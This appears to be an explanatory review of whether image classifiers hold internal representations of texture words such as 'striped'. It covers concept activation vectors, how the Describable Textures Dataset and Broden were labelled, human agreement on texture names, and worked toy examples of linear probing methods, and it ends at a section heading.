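# Do human texture words such as "striped" and "bumpy" match well-defined representations inside neural networks?

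## What would it mean for a network to have a representation of "striped"?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Most are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled photographs. Given a photograph of a zebra, a good classifier returns its highest score for "zebra". "Striped" is usually not on the list, and the word also applies to things other than zebras. *From BoW to CNN* (2018), a survey of texture recognition, mentions both the striped zebra and the striped tiger. Still, people naturally suppose that the network recognizes zebras partly by their stripes, and that something inside it therefore corresponds to the word "striped".

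### Layers, units and directions

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The numbers then go through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer's scores match the labels.

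In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a *channel*, a map of how strongly the filter responded at each position. A *unit* is a single channel or, in other kinds of layer, a single neuron, whose response researchers can measure separately. The numbers that units produce for an image are their *activations*, and a layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector. A layer with 14 rows, 14 columns and 512 channels has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations, so it represents each image as a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions.

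A *direction* is a vector in that space. Moving along it can change many units at once, in fixed proportions. In a toy layer with three units, moving along the direction (2, −1, 0) raises the first unit's activation by two for every one it lowers the second's, and leaves the third's unchanged. To measure how far an image lies along a direction **v**, one multiplies each entry of its activation vector **a** by the matching entry of **v** and adds the results, which is written **a** · **v**. A single unit corresponds to a direction with a one in one place and zeros elsewhere, so a search for stripes among directions has far more candidates than a search among single units.

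Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and give each patch its own vector. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each patch's vector draw on the vectors of all the others, at any distance. A convolutional filter takes in only a small neighbourhood, which widens gradually with depth. Many transformers also have an extra vector, the CLS token, which belongs to no patch and from which the network computes the final class scores.

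### The 2018 conjecture

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017, published at a conference in 2018), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues made the supposition about stripes testable. They represented the concept as the direction that best separates a network's activations for striped photographs from its activations for random ones. They hypothesised that dotted, striped and meshed textures probably have internal representations, which are correlated or overlap.

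The conjecture takes up a single sentence, which serves to motivate a way of comparing related concepts. Its two halves are somewhat in tension. Kim and colleagues regarded overlap as natural, since related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often give directions that are far from perpendicular. But the more the directions for dots, stripes and meshes overlap, the harder it is to argue that the network has three separate representations rather than one vague response to busy patterns.

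Texture, the kind of property "striped" describes, also needs to be distinguished from shape and material. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define texture by repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and shape by contours and spatial arrangement, including the arrangement of small parts. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015) built the main collection of images for texture words. In *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, they point out that "veined" fits both leaves and marble, and that not all marble is veined. When they labelled 1,000 photographs of ten materials with texture words, knowing the word or the material reduced uncertainty about the other by only about 14% in one direction and 0.5% in the other. Texture does help people identify materials, along with cues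 such as reflectance and transparency, as *The representation of material categories in the brain* notes. The distinction between texture and shape is less clear. Cimpoi and colleagues excluded "corrugated" as a word about surface shape or touch but kept "bumpy", which seems much the same.

### Five claims

People who say that a network represents stripes may have any of these in mind:

1. *Prediction.* From the activations alone, a simple classifier can tell whether an image shows stripes.
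2. *Use.* The network's own output depends on that information.
3. *Stability.* The result survives a change of example photographs, training run or layer.
4. *Separation.* Whatever responds to stripes does not respond in the same way to zigzags, to black and white, or to zebras as such.
5. *Location.* Particular units, layers or image positions carry the information.

Prediction is the easiest to establish. A researcher freezes the network, trains a classifier on its activations, and checks whether the classifier sorts new photographs correctly. High accuracy is evidence that the network represents "striped". Low accuracy is some evidence that it doesn't, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a linear classifier can also fail when the information is present in another format. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of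 the retina, whose signals contain the information needed to identify an object but need heavy processing by the brain before a linear classifier could read it. The raw pixels of a zebra photograph also contain all the information about its stripes. A successful classifier is therefore evidence that the network has converted that information into a format that simple arithmetic can read.

None of that shows that the network uses the stripe information. To establish that, someone has to change the activations, for instance by removing the stripe information while leaving the rest alone, and see whether the zebra score falls. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing a property often left the predictions unchanged. A network that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes might carry readable stripe information in every layer without it affecting either score. *Causality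 ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this kind of mismatch and the reverse in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a linear classifier could read the count accurately from the vectors of patches containing objects, but those vectors had no causal influence on the output. In the middle layers, the object patches did influence the output, although the classifier could read the count from them only weakly.

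A direction can affect the network's output and still be an accident of the photographs used to find it. If fresh sets of striped photographs gave nearly the same direction with nearly the same effect, that would be evidence that the direction is stable. Kim and colleagues partially checked for this by training each concept's direction repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and keeping only concepts whose influence on a class stayed consistent. This check excluded a result from one layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, in which "dotted" had a high influence on "zebra". A single training run might have led someone to conclude that the network recognises zebras by dots.

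Stability is harder to define across layers, because directions in different layers are vectors in different spaces. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) count two such directions as consistent if adding the first in the earlier layer and running the network forward produces the same activations in the later layer as adding the second there.

A direction can be stable across batches of photographs and still mix stripes with something else. If most photographs people collect for "striped" show black and white stripes, each new batch will give much the same direction, and that direction will respond partly to black and white. Repeating the procedure will not reveal the problem, because every batch shares it. Nicolson and colleagues call this *entanglement*, and their example is a direction labeled "striped" that also encodes red. The test is to try the direction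 on red things without stripes and on striped things without red. If plain red objects score higher than other plain objects, the label is incomplete. Kim and colleagues found a case of overlap when they ranked photographs of stripes by their closeness to a direction for "CEO" and the top three were pinstripes.

Two kinds of information can be separable in a network even if no group of units is reserved for either. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tried to split the activations of trained vision models into a part for content (objects, shapes, layout) and a part for style (texture, palette, artistic rendering). When they sorted the units of Swin-Base, a vision transformer, into two groups, an image's nearest neighbours in the style group shared its style only about 1.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content group did.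 When each part could instead draw on weighted mixtures of all the units, the ratio rose to about 16. The main exception was ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, in which style retrieval was weak however the activations were split. "Style" is a much broader notion than "striped", and for vision models the experiment only compared images and did not test whether removing one part damages the classifier's decisions.

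A representation of "striped" may be tied to particular positions in the image as well as to particular units. A layer may represent stripes on the left differently from stripes on the right, and Nicolson and colleagues call a direction *spatially dependent* when it responds more to a concept in one position than in another. A response that changes as the same stripes move across the image would be evidence of this kind of location.

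### When information counts as a representation

In machine learning, "representation" often just means a layer's activations. In that sense, every network that processes a zebra photograph has a representation of the photograph, but this doesn't show that the network represents stripes. Philosophers of cognitive science usually call an internal state a representation only if it helps explain what the system does, so that without it the system would have failed at its task.

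Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three testable criteria for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. She wrote about language models, but the criteria also apply to image models. The activations must carry *information* about the property, the system must *use* that information to perform its task, and *misrepresentation* must be possible, meaning that the activations could at least in principle represent the property incorrectly for some input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) summarises the first two criteria by describing representations as results of features in the input and causes of the model's behaviour.

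Misrepresentation is the least obvious of the three. A photo of a plain brown horse with bars of shadow from a slatted fence across its flank might move a network's activations in the "striped" direction and lead it to return "zebra". This could equally mean that the network wrongly represented the horse as striped, or that the state only ever stood for parallel dark bars, in which case it was accurate and the mistake came later. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces to Jerry Fodor. If a state stands for whatever it correlates with, it stands for "stripes or shadows" and can never be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty for cells in the visual cortex, which could be taken to represent an edge, an object's boundary or a small element of texture. The usual response is to consider what the state is for by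 examining the task and the later parts of the system that use the state.

Harding gives each criterion a test. For information, it is enough to find a classifier that succeeds on new inputs. The reasoning goes through mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations *h* reduces uncertainty about a property *Z*:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The expected cross-entropy error of a classifier that predicts Z from h is at least H(Z | h). If half the photographs show stripes, H(Z) is one bit, so if a classifier has an expected error of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about stripes.

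To test whether the network uses the representation, the researcher alters the activations so that every plausible classifier becomes less certain about stripes while classifiers for other properties give the same answers as before. The network should then make the mistakes expected from losing information about stripes. Labelling a zebra "horse" is good evidence of use, whereas labelling it "teapot" suggests that the alteration damaged something else. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher starts with the network's existing mistakes. If the network labels a blurred, plain horse "zebra", the researcher pushes the activations towards "not striped", again leaving other properties alone, and the score for "horse" should rise.

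To test whether a network uses its representation of stripes, an experiment has to change that representation and leave other properties alone. If the stripe direction also carries black and white, deleting it removes both, and a lower zebra score proves little about stripes. Harding accepts that nobody can check every other property, and treats her tests as an ideal that real experiments approach by degrees. A network could meet all three criteria without having a stripe unit, because Harding takes a representation to be a pattern of activations across all the inputs in a task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise holds that what carries a representation in a network is not generally a neuron or a set of neurons, and that one often has to rotate the activation space to find it.

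Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion and objects to making representation relative to a task, arguing that this makes claims about representation less general. Baker and colleagues distinguish between states that carry information, states that carry useful information or hold it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. They argue that each notion of representation suits different research.

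Whether a network represents a texture such as "striped" seems to depend on the task. Baker and colleagues note that the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for the route to food, but becomes relevant when the rat wants to climb out. Similarly, stripes help distinguish a zebra from a horse but not from a striped awning. An experiment showing that a network uses stripes to classify zebras is therefore evidence only about that class, and researchers would have to repeat it for tigers.

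## How were texture words turned into labelled images, and do people agree on them?

Testing whether a network represents "striped" requires photographs that somebody has already labelled as striped. Researchers mostly take them from the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), a collection of 5,640 web images that Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues presented in *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2014). The team sorted the images under 47 English words from a 1990s psychology experiment. Any quirks in the words or photographs carry over to any direction that a researcher finds with them.

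### The 1997 lexicon

In *The Texture Lexicon*, Bhushan, Rao and Lohse (1997) asked whether people group texture words on a common basis. They analysed people's groupings of 98 words with hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar items first and then keeps merging the groups. They found eleven major clusters, ranging from words for random textures to words for repetitive ones. The clusters stayed intact under multidimensional scaling, which places words in a space so that those people treat as similar lie close together. Three dimensions seemed to organise the space: repetitive versus non-repetitive, linear versus circular, and simple versus complex.

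The three-dimensional map had a "stress" of 0.18, where zero is a perfect fit. Bhushan and colleagues took this to mean that three dimensions explain 82% of the variance. That is a loose reading, because stress measures how badly the distances fit, not a share of variance. The map still preserves much of the structure in people's groupings.

Pictures had received similar treatment. Rao and Lohse (1996), in *Towards a texture naming system*, had 20 people group and rate 56 photographs from the Brodatz album, a book of textures that vision researchers long used as test material. The second experiment in *The Texture Lexicon* then measured how closely categories of words correspond to categories of images. The measure was Pearson's coefficient of contingency:

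C = √(χ² / (χ² + N))

Here N is the number of judgements in a table of words against images, and χ² grows as the counts in the table depart from those expected if words and images were unrelated. C is zero when there is no relation and is always below one. It was 0.63 when people matched words to given images and 0.56 when they matched images to given words. Bhushan and colleagues concluded that the word and image categories are strongly related, especially where both express the same property. An earlier conference paper, Rao, Bhushan and Lohse (1996), *Relationship between texture terms and texture images*, reports the same coefficients and gives the example that words about repetition go with images of repetitive textures.

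The coefficient of 0.63 is hard to interpret without the table behind it, but it is compatible with a lot of disagreement. Suppose there were eleven categories of words and eleven of images, all equally common, with the mismatches spread evenly. People would then produce a coefficient of 0.63 if they chose the matching category about a third of the time, compared with one time in eleven by guessing. The real table was probably less even.

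The result also concerns families of words rather than individual words. It is good evidence that people link words for repetition to repetitive-looking pictures, but much weaker evidence that they would separate striped pictures from banded ones. DTD treats each of its 47 words as a separate class, which gives it more than four classes for every cluster in the lexicon.

### From 98 words to 5,640 photographs

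Cimpoi and colleagues began with the 98 words and removed those that did not seem visual. Along with "corrugated" they dropped "messy", as highly subjective and not tied to any well-defined visual feature, and the conference poster by Cimpoi and colleagues adds "jumbled" and "rhythmic" to the discarded words. They then merged near-synonyms, so that "coiled", "spiralled" and "corkscrewed" became one term. The 47 words that remained fall loosely into families, though Cimpoi and colleagues list them alphabetically:

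- lines and folds: striped, lined, banded, zigzagged, crosshatched, stratified, grooved, pleated
- grids and nets: grid, chequered, waffled, meshed, honeycombed, woven, knitted, braided, interlaced, lacelike, cobwebbed
- spots: dotted, polka-dotted, freckled, flecked, studded, sprinkled
- bumps and holes: bumpy, bubbly, pitted, potholed, porous, perforated
- curves and veins: swirly, spiralled, paisley, veined, marbled
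- patches: blotchy, stained, smeared
- the rest: scaly, wrinkled, cracked, matted, fibrous, gauzy, frilly, crystalline

The merging was fairly light. "Banded", "lined" and "striped" were all kept as separate words, as were "flecked", "freckled" and "sprinkled". Some words describe a pattern that could appear on anything (dotted), while others name the way something was made (knitted) or a kind of damage (potholed).

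Cimpoi and colleagues then searched Google and Flickr for the words and related terms, with queries such as "coiled pattern", and downloaded about 100,000 images, roughly 2,000 per word. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, removed images with low resolution, poor quality or watermarks, and images in which the texture did not fill almost the whole frame. According to the poster, the texture had to fill at least 90% of the image, and some images that fell short could be cropped to qualify.

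The researchers then wrote instructions for each word, with a dictionary definition and examples of textures that did and did not match. Three workers voted on each candidate image. The researchers shortlisted about 200 images per word from those with the most votes, checked them for remaining errors, and kept 120. About one in eighteen of the downloaded images made it into the dataset.

This procedure deliberately favours clear, close-up examples. When texture fills the image, researchers can study how to describe it without first having to find it. But in most photographs a texture covers only part of an object, with other things around it, and Cimpoi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes datasets of this kind somewhat removed from practical use. They built a separate benchmark for textures in cluttered scenes. A classifier trained on DTD learns "striped" from images filled with stripes,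 so a researcher who applies it to a zebra standing in grass is assuming that what it learned carries over.

### The other words that fit an image

At this stage each image was labelled with one word, its *key attribute*, but any of the other 46 words might also apply. Marble, for example, can be veined, stratified and cracked at once. Asking five people about every remaining word for every image would have required about 1.2 million yes-or-no answers and cost $12,000 even at one cent each.

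Cimpoi and colleagues therefore had workers check every word for only 12 of the 120 images under each key attribute. From those 12 they estimated p(q′ | q), the probability that another word q′ applies to an image whose key attribute is q. For the other 108 images, workers checked only words with a non-negligible probability, and the researchers assumed the rest did not apply. The 2014 paper gives four or five likely extra words per image, while the 2016 journal version describes checking around ten. Both evaluate the method with ten.

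A refinement also took account of what each image looks like. A classifier for q′, trained on DTD itself, gives the image a score c, which the function σ(c) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) turns into a probability. Cimpoi and colleagues then adjusted that probability for the key attribute:

p(q′ | image, q) ∝ σ(c) × [p(q′ | q) / (1 − p(q′ | q))] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

The constant p₀ is 1/47, the classifier's prior probability for any given word. If "lined" applied to 3 of the 12 fully checked striped images, p(q′ | q) would be 0.25, and the two factors in brackets would multiply the classifier's estimate by 1/3 × 46, or about 15. "Lined" would then go near the top of the list of words to check for every other striped image that looks even slightly lined.

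With ten questions per image, the procedure recovered all the words for at least 75% of the images. For another 20%, it missed one word in four on average. The researchers got these figures by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back some of the fully checked images and testing whether the procedure would have found their words.

Twelve images are a small sample for estimating which words go together. If a word applies to one striped photograph in twenty, there is a 54% chance that it applies to none of the twelve. Its raw estimated probability would then be zero, and so would its adjusted score, even for an image that the word fitted well. The absence of a word from an image's labels is therefore weaker evidence than its presence.

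DTD defines two tasks, one with all the words that apply to an image and one with only its key attribute. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, distributes a copy that labels each image with only the key attribute, so many users never see the additional words. Someone who trains a concept classifier for "striped" on this copy, with the other DTD images as negatives, trains it to treat every photograph filed under "lined" or "banded" as not striped, though some of these presumably are striped by anyone's standard. The resulting direction may then point partly towards whatever separates the search results for "striped" from those for "lined".

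### Accepting a word and choosing one

The workers who voted on DTD's key attributes saw an image that a search engine had returned for a word, along with the word's definition, and decided whether the image matched. They were not asked to name the texture themselves. Cimpoi and colleagues used the votes to select the images with the most support, so the votes don't measure how often people agree.

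Cimpoi and colleagues report that they searched Google and Flickr for each word and then had people judge the images, but some later papers describe the process differently. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, write that annotators looked at images and assigned the words that described them best, and that the researchers kept images with enough agreement. They conclude that the classes reflect shared perceptual judgements, and use them to measure how human-like a network's handling of texture is. *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* (2024) traces the images to Flickr alone. If Cimpoi and colleagues' account is right, the labels show that people accept "striped" for these images when someone suggests it. They would show that people separate striped textures from the other 46 kinds only if people had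 chosen from all 47 words and agreed. When a network's grouping of the images differs from DTD's classes, the mismatch may therefore come from the words as well as the network.

People can agree closely on which textures belong together but disagree on what to call them. In *Categorization and naming of surface texture and color*, Brown and Lindsey (2024) gave 16 people 99 physical samples that varied in colour and in texture, such as ridged, bumpy, burlap and glitter. The participants sorted the samples by appearance in any way they liked, then gave one term for each group. Eleven sorted by texture, and their groups showed 95% agreement. They named the groups slowly and with difficulty, producing 100 different terms, and any two of them used the same term for only 11.7% of the samples on average. Words such as "woven" and "shiny" each covered several different textures. Among the people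 who sorted by colour, pairs agreed on the term for 87.4% of the samples, though only four people had sorted purely by colour.

The 11.7% figure doesn't transfer directly to DTD. The samples were real materials, many of which differed more in gloss or fabric than in pattern, and "bumpy" is the only texture on Brown and Lindsey's list that is also a DTD word. People might well agree more about stripes and polka dots. But the experiment does show that people can share a perceptual category without sharing a word for it, and DTD has to rely on words to define its categories.

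A follow-up gives a more favourable picture of texture words. In *Communicating about color and texture* (Brown, McDonald and Lindsey, 2025), 46 pairs of adults played a sorting game. The first player divided samples into two, three or five groups by colour or by texture and named each group. The second player saw only the names and tried to sort the samples the same way. Texture words worked about as well as colour words, as measured by the mutual information between the two players' sortings. So people who would not choose the same word can often understand each other's. This is closer to what DTD's workers did, since they also started from someone else's word. However, the game had at most five groups, and the players only had to tell those groups apart. A person who can sort "striped" from "dotted" and "woven" may still struggle to distinguish "striped", "banded" and "lined".

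The photographs can also make a word harder to apply. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) gave ten graduate students 200 ordinary object photographs each, with four texture words to choose from for every photograph. One of the four came from an automatic method that compares a network's response to the photograph with its responses to texture images. The students chose the method's word in 61% of cases, against 25% for random guessing. The rate was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy", but 13% for "cobwebbed". These figures measure how often students agreed with the method, not how often they agreed with each other. The students called several photographs of snakes "swirly", after the coils of the body, where the method had chosen "flecked", after the scales. This confusion between a surface's texture and an object's shape is less likely with DTD's images, where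 the texture fills the frame.

Recent work does not seem to have tested whether people, given DTD's images and a free choice among its 47 words, would pick the key attribute. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 51 people saw sets of three textures for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. All three images came from the DTD class "braided" and differed in whether they were original photographs or the output of one of three synthesis programs. Participants did not need to know any texture words.

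### Overlapping words, stray objects and wrong labels

Some overlaps come from the words themselves. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that everything polka-dotted is also dotted, and that people use "smeared" and "stained" interchangeably. If a network gives nearly the same response to both members of such a pair, the similarity may reflect English usage.

Written definitions don't reliably distinguish the words either, because a definition of one can bring in another. *Instruction Distillation* (2026) lists instructions for recognising DTD's classes. One instruction describes banded textures as parallel lines of "varying widths and spacing", and another describes them as "horizontal stripes of equal width". The instructions for "marbled" also begin with parallel bands, and those for "woven" describe a grid. These instructions are meant for a recognition system,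 so they are not evidence of how people see the images.

Objects in the photographs are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to isolate a texture. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined image collections used to test whether a classifier notices when an image belongs to none of its classes. The classes were the thousand object categories of ImageNet, the photo collection on which many image classifiers train, so the test images should contain none of those objects. The researchers looked through 400 random DTD images, left out the unclear ones, and found ImageNet objects in 25.6% (give or take about four percentage points for a sample of that size). The share was still 20.0% without the images for bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled, four DTD words that practically name an ImageNet class.

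They note that the images for "striped" often show zebras. This matters for the best-known test of stripes in a network, which checks whether moving activations in the "striped" direction raises the score for "zebra". If researchers learn that direction partly from pictures of zebras, the score should rise even if the network has no general representation of stripes, because the direction would partly represent zebras. The obvious precaution is to remove the zebras from the positive images first.

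Some of DTD's labels may also be plain mistakes, but nobody seems to have published an audit of them in 2025 or 2026. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two projects in which people relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. One project found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong and the other found 15.7%, and the two agree on whether a given label is right for 86% of the images. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten broad classes, only 0.8% of labels were wrong. These error rates vary too widely to suggest one for DTD, though its creators did check each shortlist by hand.

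Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong had a wrong label, so an audit of DTD might start with the images that every classifier misses. Errors would be harder to define in DTD. People can check whether a photograph contains a zebra, but Cimpoi and colleagues describe texture attributes as *subjective* properties, which depend on human judgement as well as on the object. A measure that Guo used for a set of questions about images would suit DTD better. It counts an official answer as disputed when fewer than half of ten annotators gave it.

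### Texture words and materials

Cimpoi and colleagues contrast texture words with materials, which they regard as objective. They tested how the two are related on 1,000 material photographs from the Flickr Material Dataset. For each word, let A record whether the word applies to a photograph and C record which material the photograph shows. Dividing the mutual information I(A; C) by H(C) gives the share of the uncertainty about the material that the word removes, and dividing it by H(A) gives the share of the uncertainty about the word that the material removes. Cimpoi and colleagues report averages of about 14% for the first share and 0.5% for the second, but these percentages seem to be the wrong way round.

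That can't be right, because mutual information is the same in both directions, so the larger share must belong to the variable with less uncertainty to begin with. Ten equally common materials have log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of uncertainty, while a yes-or-no variable has at most one bit, so the share for the word must be larger.

The two figures are almost certainly swapped. Knowing the material would then remove about 14% of the uncertainty about whether a word applies, and knowing whether the word applies would remove about 0.5% of the uncertainty about the material. This makes the rest of the arithmetic consistent, with shared information of about 0.017 bits and H(A) of about 0.12 bits, which is the uncertainty of a word that applies to one or two photographs in a hundred.

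The authors' conclusion, that knowing the word tells you little about the material and vice versa, still holds after the correction. But the 0.5% is low partly because any single word seldom applies. A word carries only 0.12 bits of information, so it could remove at most 3.6% of the uncertainty about the material. Words are more informative in combination. When Cimpoi and colleagues described each photograph only by the scores of their 47 word classifiers, they could identify its material 55.9% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. A network that has to recognise materials would gain little from tracking "striped" alone, but much more from tracking many texture properties together.

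### From DTD to Broden

DTD entered research on the insides of networks largely through Broden, a larger dataset whose name is short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built Broden for *Network Dissection* because they needed labelled images to compare single units with a wide range of human concepts. They combined five existing datasets. ADE supplied scenes, objects and parts; Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part added more objects and parts; OpenSurfaces supplied materials; and DTD supplied all the textures.

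| Source | Kind of concept | Average images per label | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | Textures | 140 | 47 |
| OpenSurfaces | Materials | 1,703 | 32 |
| Automatic labelling of every pixel | Colours | 59,250 | 11 |
| Pascal-Part and ADE | Parts | 854 | 234 |
| Pascal-Context and ADE | Objects | 491 | 584 |
| ADE | Scenes | 38 | 468 |

Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped labels with fewer than ten images. Broden averages 140 images per texture, more than DTD's 120 key images, which suggests that Broden includes at least some of the additional words from the joint annotation.

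In Broden, a texture label covers the whole image, whereas for most other concepts, including objects, parts and materials, annotators outlined the relevant pixels. Every pixel in an image labelled "striped" therefore counts as striped, even those showing the background or a zebra's eye.

The texture and object labels also come from separate sets of photographs. A zebra in one of the object datasets is outlined and labelled "zebra" but has no texture word, while a zebra in DTD is labelled "striped" but has no object label. Colour is the exception, because Bau and colleagues labelled it automatically in every image. With Broden alone, a researcher can therefore check whether something that responds to "striped" is responding to black, but not whether it is responding to zebras.

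Researchers also use DTD directly. *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* calls it perhaps the most popular texture dataset to date. Hoak and colleagues describe earlier work in which two of them fed DTD images to object classifiers to see which objects the networks would predict. The classifiers labelled waffled textures as waffle irons and polka-dotted ones as shower curtains.

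## How is a classifier for a texture word trained, and which words does it recover?

DTD contains photographs labelled "striped", but researchers need a separate method to find stripes inside a network. Kim and colleagues call the direction that separates striped photographs from random ones a *concept activation vector*, or CAV. Most later work finds it using their procedure, with small changes.

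### From photographs to a direction

1. The researcher collects positive images, which show the concept, and negative images, which are usually random photographs.
2. She runs both sets through the frozen network.
3. She records one layer's activations as a vector **a** for each image.
4. She trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. It computes a score **v** · **a** + b for each image and labels the image "striped" if the score is above zero. Training sets the weights **v**, one for each activation, and the constant b.
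5. She scales **v** to length one and uses it as the CAV.
6. She tests the classifier on images that she kept out of the training.

The weights **v** can serve as a direction because they are perpendicular to the boundary between the two labels. The boundary is the set of points where **v** · **a** + b = 0. If **a**₁ and **a**₂ both lie on it, subtracting one equation from the other gives **v** · (**a**₁ − **a**₂) = 0, so **v** is perpendicular to any line within the boundary. Moving along **v** is therefore the shortest route from "not striped" to "striped".

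The procedure needs few photographs. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one experiment, and their test sets were a third the size of their training sets. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of images for three networks and recommend at least 60 per concept.

Two kinds of linear classifier are common. A *support vector machine* (SVM) places the boundary so that the gap between the two sets is as wide as possible. *Logistic regression* turns each score into a probability and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes a problem with logistic regression when there are so few images and so many activations. Once a boundary separates the training images perfectly, doubling **v** and b leaves the boundary in place but raises the probability of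 every correct label, so the weights can grow without limit. Only the direction of the weights is meaningful, and it depends partly on the training algorithm. Plain gradient descent tends towards the SVM's direction, while Adam, a popular alternative, reaches a noticeably different one. Two researchers using the same photographs and network can therefore get different CAVs because their software has different defaults.

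### Four images and two units

Suppose a layer has only two units. Two striped photographs give the activations (4, 2) and (5, 4), and two random photographs give (1, 3) and (2, 1).

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average of the random images from the average of the striped ones. The striped images average (4.5, 3) and the random ones (1.5, 2), so the difference is (3, 1), which gives unit one three times the weight of unit two. Dividing this vector by its length, √(3² + 1²) = √10 ≈ 3.16, gives (0.95, 0.32), which has the same direction and length 1.

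With the unscaled direction, an image's score is three times the activation of unit one plus the activation of unit two. The striped images score 14 and 19, and the random ones score 6 and 7. The natural cut-off is 11.5, the score of the point midway between the two averages, (3, 2.5), and it classifies all four images correctly.

An SVM finds a slightly different direction. The widest gap between the two groups runs from (2, 1) to (4, 2), so the SVM's direction is (2, 1), or (0.89, 0.45) at unit length. With (2, 1), the striped images score 10 and 14, the random ones both score 5, and the cut-off is 7.5. This direction is about eight degrees from the difference of means, but the two can classify a new image differently. An image at (3, 2) scores 11 by the difference of means, just under the cut-off of 11.5, and 8 by the SVM, just over its cut-off, so only the SVM classifies it as striped.

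Unusual images also affect the methods differently. If the striped image at (5, 4) moved to (8, 4), the SVM's direction would stay the same, because that image is far from the boundary. The difference of means would change to (4.5, 1), or (0.98, 0.22) when scaled to length 1.

Fisher's linear discriminant, an older method, also accounts for how much each unit varies within a group. In both groups, unit two's standard deviation is twice unit one's, so its variance is four times as large. The discriminant therefore divides unit two's weight by four, which gives (3, 0.25), or roughly (1.00, 0.08) after rescaling.

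| Method | Direction | At unit length |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (3, 1) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| Support vector machine | (2, 1) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | (3, 0.25) | (1.00, 0.08) |

All three directions separate the four images perfectly, so accuracy on these images gives no reason to prefer any of them as the network's direction for stripes.

### Fitting a boundary or subtracting averages

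FastCAV, proposed by Schmalwasser and colleagues, is essentially the difference of means. It subtracts the average of all images from the average of the concept images. In the example, that gives (4.5, 3) − (3, 2.5) = (1.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the difference of means, (3, 1). The two methods always give the same direction when the sets are equal in size, because the overall average then lies halfway between the group averages.

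FastCAV was 46.4 times faster than an SVM on average, and up to 63.6 times faster. The speed is useful because checking that a CAV is stable can require training it hundreds of times.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also describe when the shortcut is exact. If each group's activations follow a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in every direction, there are no unreliable units to discount, and Fisher's discriminant reduces to the difference of means. An earlier result shows that the SVM's direction is the one Fisher's discriminant would give if it used only the images that fix the SVM's boundary. Three of the four images fix the boundary in the toy example, and in large layers nearly all the images can. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained SVMs on the last layer before ResNet-50's classification step, 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random ones helped to fix the boundary.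 An SVM in such a layer therefore resembles an average over all the images much more than the toy example suggests.

Schmalwasser and colleagues accept that these conditions are unrealistic, so they also compared the methods on eight networks. For the seven networks on which the SVMs finished in reasonable time, the cosine similarity between the two methods' directions, averaged over concepts and layers, was between 0.81 and 0.90. Cosine similarity is one for vectors that point the same way and zero for perpendicular ones. Two arbitrary directions in a space of 100,000 dimensions would nearly always have a similarity within 0.01 of zero, so the resemblance is strong, although the directions are still roughly 25 to 36 degrees apart.

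Accuracy hardly differed on average. FastCAV was more accurate for 43.6% of the CAVs and the SVM for 36.9%, and they tied on the rest. The two differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8% of cases. In the worst case, one layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the SVM reached 95% and FastCAV only 55%, close to guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the two averages lie close together compared with the spread of the images, which makes the direction between them almost useless.

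Fisher's full discriminant did worse than both in most networks, averaging 72% in ResNet-50 against 89% for FastCAV. This is probably because it has to estimate how every pair of units varies together. A layer of 100,352 units has about five billion pairs, far too many to estimate from 120 photographs.

### Which of DTD's words come back

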